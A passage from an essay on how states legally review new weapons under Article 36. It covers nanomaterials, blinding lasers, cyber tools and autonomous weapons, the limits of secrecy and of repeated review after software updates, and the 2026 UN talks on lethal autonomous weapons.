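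Both conventions allow work for peaceful and protective purposes, so a reviewer also needs evidence of what the material is for. A capsule that carries medicine through the body could carry a toxin instead. If one of a conventional weapon's materials turns out to be poisonous, the weapon counts as a chemical weapon only if the user intends to exploit the poison.

The ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect is similarly limited to weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with such fragments. A shell that wounds people by driving undetectable nanofibre splinters into them would be unlawful. A bomb that kills by blast and also leaves undetectable particles in survivors' lungs would probably pass, because the particles are a side effect. The NGO Article 36 questions whether such materials are compatible with the "letter and spirit" of the ban, but a reviewer would have trouble ignoring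 the word "primary".

### Harm that may appear years later

These bans mostly concern weapons that work by poisoning people or by leaving undetectable fragments in them. When nanomaterials do harm as a by-product, the reviewer has to rely on the rules on superfluous injury and the environment. On superfluous injury, Boothby writes in *Conflict Law* (2014), which Nasu quotes, that a reviewer should focus on whether the nanotechnology makes "a significant difference" to the weapon's wounding effect or to the suffering it causes. This test settles many cases quickly, such as that of a rifle with a tougher coating, which inflicts the same wound as before.

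There may be no known answer for a bomb that releases metal nanoparticles. Nasu cites studies that found toxic effects from carbon nanotubes and from very small particles of silver, zinc, cobalt and nickel. In one study, titanium dioxide nanoparticles damaged the DNA of mice. Harmful particles typically inflame the lungs when inhaled and can cause heart and circulatory problems. But scientists did not know conclusively how toxic engineered nanomaterials are in general, and they had very little information on how long these materials last in the environment. Tests on the ordinary form of a material may not help, because some substances are toxic only as very small particles.

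Nasu and Boothby start from the same rule, but Nasu sees more difficulty in applying it. He distinguishes injury, meaning immediate physical damage, from suffering, which can include permanent harm. He considers interpreting suffering to include illness after the war. This idea has some precedent, since the long-term effect of blinded veterans on society reportedly influenced the negotiations on blinding lasers. Even under this broad interpretation, someone would have to show that the weapon caused the illness. A veteran with lung disease may have breathed in smoke, fuel and particles from several weapons, as well as dust from buildings that contained nanomaterials.

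A reviewer who does not know how many survivors will fall ill, or how badly, cannot weigh their suffering against the weapon's military advantage. According to Nasu, a review must consider all the relevant scientific evidence on health, but that leaves open what a reviewer should do when the evidence is inconclusive. Article 36 recommends a precautionary approach and acknowledges that people disagree about what it requires. Some would not allow a product without safety data, while others would develop rules as the technology matures.

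Boothby's question could easily favour approval, since a report reads the same whether there is no significant difference or nobody has found one. A careful reviewer would state which applies. The state could also monitor exposed soldiers and repeat the review if they fell ill. New medical evidence about an unchanged weapon seems as good a reason for another review as the changes that Buchan lists.

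The same problem arises under the environmental rule, which is stricter because military advantage cannot excuse widespread, long-term and severe damage. Nasu notes that some engineered particles could travel long distances and, unlike toxic chemicals, do not dissolve or biodegrade. He interprets the rule as covering damage a state should have known about, but finds it unclear how much knowledge that requires. In 2015 he doubted whether the evidence would ever be strong enough to prove a violation.

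### More precise versions of restricted weapons

Nanotechnology can also make lasers more powerful. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Nasu therefore considers the solid-state laser that the US Navy announced for the USS *Ponce* in 2013 to be lawful under the protocol, even if it might blind someone. In Boothby's example of how this rule connects with cyber weapons, it would be unlawful to add software that steered a laser towards enemy soldiers' eyes. A reviewer therefore has to examine the design of the laser and its control software as well as the injuries it can cause.

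Greater precision can also weaken the reasons for an old ban. Nasu imagines a projectile that explodes inside a person's body but harms nobody nearby. In a crowded street it might spare bystanders whom an ordinary weapon would kill, but it would inflict the kind of wound that states renounced at St Petersburg in 1868. Nasu, who credits Boothby's comments with helping him develop the argument, sees a conflict between the humanitarian aims of protecting civilians and limiting combatants' suffering. He thinks the customary rule could change if states came to accept such munitions. Until they do, a reviewer should reject the projectile.

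The same applies to nanocapsules that could deliver an incapacitating drug to one person without it spreading to others. They would remove one of the main practical objections to chemical weapons, but their use in war would still be banned. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes an exception for law enforcement, so the reviewer would need to know whether soldiers were meant to use the capsules in battle or in policing.

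### What evidence each technology requires

A reviewer of a cyber tool has to decide whether the code is a weapon and then find out what its target is connected to. For autonomous weapons, the reviewer mainly lacks evidence of how they behave in use, and for nanomaterials, evidence of their effects on people and the environment, which may take decades to collect.

The reviewer's options when that evidence is missing also depend on the technology. The commander's legal adviser can finish assessing a generic cyber tool once the force has chosen a target. A reviewer can restrict an autonomous weapon to places where planners know roughly how many civilians to expect. Neither solution helps much with a bomb that might cause lung disease fifteen years later, because the commander who uses it will probably know no more about that risk than the reviewer did.

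## Can national reviews keep new weapons within the law?

In 2016 Boothby suggested that campaigners might do better to get the existing rules properly applied. His suggestion relied on states reviewing their weapons, but most do not appear to do so. In 2006 the ICRC knew of nine states with a review procedure. Jevglevskaja later found at least twenty, partly by interviewing the responsible officials in Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland. Buchan put the number at fewer than twenty in 2026. The figures may differ because Jevglevskaja includes Russia, Italy and Finland, which only told other governments at arms control talks that they comply with Article 36. Eighteen of Jevglevskaja's twenty states are parties to Additional Protocol I, or about one party in ten.

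Boothby himself complained about poor compliance, and the fact that few states have tried reviews doesn't show that reviews fail. The twenty states that conduct them include large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and France, so a review in one of those countries might stop an unlawful weapon before anyone else can buy it. Jevglevskaja mentions estimates that many other states may rely on reviews done elsewhere. But a buyer may have joined different treaties from the seller or plan to use the weapon differently. Article 36 is nearly fifty years old, so anyone who wants to try existing law first needs to explain why more states would start applying it now.

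According to Jevglevskaja, India has been sceptical of national weapons reviews in general, and China and Brazil have questioned their value for autonomous weapons. At a UN meeting in 2016, some delegations objected that national reviews could achieve little without common international standards.

### Secret reviews with no set procedure

Common standards are lacking because Article 36 obliges a state to judge its own weapons but prescribes no procedure. Damian Copeland's *Legal review of new technology weapons* treats this self-regulation as one source of states' difficulties. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) points out that the treaty leaves open who should take part, how they should decide and what records they should keep. The reviewer usually works for the government that wants the weapon, and outsiders rarely see the result.

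Some of the secrecy is justified, because an enemy that knew the conditions in which a state's sensors fail would know how to hide from them. But a state can describe its procedure without releasing test results, as Denmark did when it published its regulation on reviews in 2018. Governments have also begun to compare methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva in March 2025 at which officials explained how their countries review such weapons. The Australian government convened it after two earlier meetings in Sydney.

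These exchanges can spread good practice and save money, which matters to small states because the evidence for a review can be expensive to collect. The ICRC also recommends giving military lawyers technical training in the systems they examine. None of this lets an outsider check whether a particular review was honest. A state could also publish its conclusion and the conditions it attached to the weapon, while keeping the test data secret.

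### Old rules and unconventional weapons

Copeland also asks whether states can regulate "tomorrow's weapons with yesterday's laws". States wrote most weapons law with conventional weapons in mind, and there may be no treaty on a new technology. The reviewer then has only general principles, such as the ban on superfluous injury, and it may be unclear how they apply.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because Jevglevskaja notes that no specific treaty covers most of the weapons states already own, so general rules govern those too. She thinks states need reviews because these rules are abstract and somebody has to work out what they mean for a particular weapon.

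Still, a good reviewer cannot supply missing evidence or change the law. With nanomaterials, the rule on superfluous injury applies, but the medical evidence may be missing. A treaty could not supply that evidence, but it could determine what states must do without it, for example by banning a material until its maker has tested it. With cyber operations, the reviewer may have all the facts and still reach a result that many people would dislike, such as finding that a month-long shutdown of a payment system involves no "weapon" because nothing is damaged. To change that result, states would have to change the rule or agree on a wider interpretation.

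### Lawyers need engineers

A lawyer cannot tell from a contract or a manual how often a sensor mistakes a bus for a tank. Backstrom and Henderson's *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) therefore calls for lawyers, engineers and operators to review a weapon together. Developers need to know the relevant law, and lawyers need to know how soldiers will use the weapon so that they can write instructions that account for its technical weaknesses.

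Test data can also mislead someone who does not know how the engineers produced them. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2008 American defence advisory report, which found that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable in the field. Developers had assessed it with unrealistic, controlled data. A reviewer who received only the laboratory score might have approved the system for conditions where nobody had shown that it worked.

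Secrecy also causes trouble inside governments. Armed forces often divide classified information among small groups, so the lawyer may not see details that the engineer takes for granted. Backstrom and Henderson ask the professions to cooperate "imaginatively" around this problem, but that won't help much if the lawyer lacks clearance. A state could refuse to approve a weapon until the reviewer has seen the test results.

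The purchase contract is a good place to secure that access. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute briefing note describes procurement as the stage when states conduct legal reviews and specify how people will interact with a weapon. If lawyers are involved by then, they can ask for a radio link that lets an operator call off an attack. Adding one to a finished weapon could be much more expensive, and the manufacturer may have no obligation to do it.

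### Weapons that change after approval

Even a thorough review describes a weapon as it was when engineers tested it. Engineers may later update its software, and some systems can adjust themselves as they collect data. The approval then applies to a version that the force no longer uses.

Suppose a reviewer has approved the invented tank-finding weapon for places with at most five civilian vehicles per tank, which keeps civilian vehicles to about one in ten of the vehicles it selects. An update raises the detection rate from 95% to 98% but also raises the share of civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks from 2% to 4%. With five civilian vehicles per tank, about one in six of the selected vehicles is now civilian, although the force is still following the reviewer's instructions.

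A small test could easily miss this. In a trial with 100 civilian vehicles, the updated software would make two or fewer mistakes nearly a quarter of the time, and so appear no worse than the approved version. With 1,000 vehicles, it would almost never make as few as the 20 mistakes expected from the approved version.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the review. Like Buchan, the ICRC requires a new review after a modification that affects the weapon's use, according to The Strategist. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft by government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, would similarly have states review changes that have "a significant impact" on the weapon's expected effects or on how it identifies, selects and engages targets. But nobody may know whether an update has a significant impact until someone tests it. A workable arrangement would be for engineers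 to repeat a standard set of tests after every update, and for the lawyer to reopen the review if the results fall outside limits set in advance.

*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) assigns much of this work to verification and validation, the technical process that usually comes before a legal review. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in realistic conditions. The article argues that the legal and technical assessments ultimately become one, because developers have to translate the law into specifications that an AI system can follow.

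The point about translation seems right. If engineers decide that a 2% error rate is acceptable for distinguishing tanks from civilian vehicles, they have made a legal judgement, whether or not they think of it as one. But if the two assessments are merged completely, a lawyer who helped choose the 2% limit would later have to judge whether it was strict enough. It would be safer for another lawyer to carry out the final review.

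Repeated review works for updates that come in distinct versions, but not for a weapon that learns during a mission, because the software may have changed again before anyone can test it. The 2025 draft would require states to ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Read narrowly, this would still allow the software to learn a looser idea of what a tank looks like while the mission parameters, such as attacking tanks in a certain valley for two hours, stayed the same. A state could prevent this by switching off learning during missions, retraining the software at base and testing the new version before using it.

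The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a later draft's requirements for tests in realistic and variable environments. It also recommends that states keep the requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Explainability would help a reviewer decide how far to trust a test. If engineers find that the software recognises tanks partly by the desert sand around them, good results on a desert range are weak evidence of how it would perform in a forest.

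### Boothby's later view

Boothby still held that every state must review its new weapons, but he became more open about where existing law falls short. In the first chapter of his 2018 book, he asked whether existing law could help with new technologies. He expected the book to show that "one size does not fit all", and that regulators would have to consider each technology and its setting. He also observed that consumer demand now arguably drives much of the innovation that armed forces later adapt. This worsens the problem of weapons that change, since a force that uses commercial software may receive updates designed for other customers.

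In 2019, Boothby wrote in *New Technologies Symposium*, a series on the law blog Opinio Juris, that some new substances do not fit easily within the existing rules on chemical and biological weapons. He concluded that they show a need for new law, "or at least for affirmation of the application of existing law". Affirming existing law is close to his 2016 position, but calling for new law goes further. He also called the law on maritime drones and undersea cables out of date, and thought the same of the law on hostilities in outer space. He accepted that secrecy has always been part of defence procurement but suggested that nanotechnology might require more openness.

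In his closing post, *New Technologies Symposium: Concluding Thoughts*, Boothby urged readers to "quit fretting that law lags behind technological advance" and look at how the law deals with each technology. Even so, he found the lack of transparency in autonomous decisions "troubling" and agreed with Wagner that it would be hard to assign responsibility among the people involved. He expected political, financial and other interests to determine which technologies states regulate, so the most dangerous ones might not come first. That is a reason to have national reviews, which a state can carry out without waiting for a treaty. But the same interests can affect a review when the government conducting it wants the weapon.

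### What states have agreed

Under the 2025 draft by government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, states "should" carry out legal reviews of autonomous weapons "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a binding treaty, asked the experts to delete the second phrase, pointing out that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation. The campaign was right to worry, because the wording could make an existing duty look optional. For states outside Additional Protocol I, such as India and Türkiye, even a recommendation would be new. The draft also encourages states to share their review practices, but it makes allowances for national security and commercial secrets, which could cover most of the useful test data.

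The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained at a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought many last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also concludes that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but that it was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

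The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system could give reviewers more to assess. It describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the new wording may cover much looser networks, in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and any of several weapons attacks it. The parts that work together may change from one attack to the next, so a reviewer might not know in advance which combination to assess. Sari thinks states might also have to review equipment that is not a weapon or a means of warfare, because it could feed information to an autonomous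 weapon. He is unsure whether states intended this.

The ICRC considered the July draft a good basis for negotiations but wanted it to do more than restate existing law. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, whereas Boothby's 2012 objection to such attacks would no longer apply if the technology became good enough. It also wanted to limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would rule out attacks on a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which can be a lawful target during the journey but may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A reviewer can impose such a limit on a particular weapon if the evidence supports it, but a treaty could apply it to every weapon in every state that joined.

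Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. In a separate United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. These positions resemble Boothby's preference for existing law, but his approach is demanding because states have to review every new weapon and reject those that fail. A government can oppose a treaty on the same grounds without reviewing any weapons.

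Before the states met in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states did not commit to this. On November 21 the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding that it would be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a result. Meanwhile, states can improve their own reviews without anyone else's consent.
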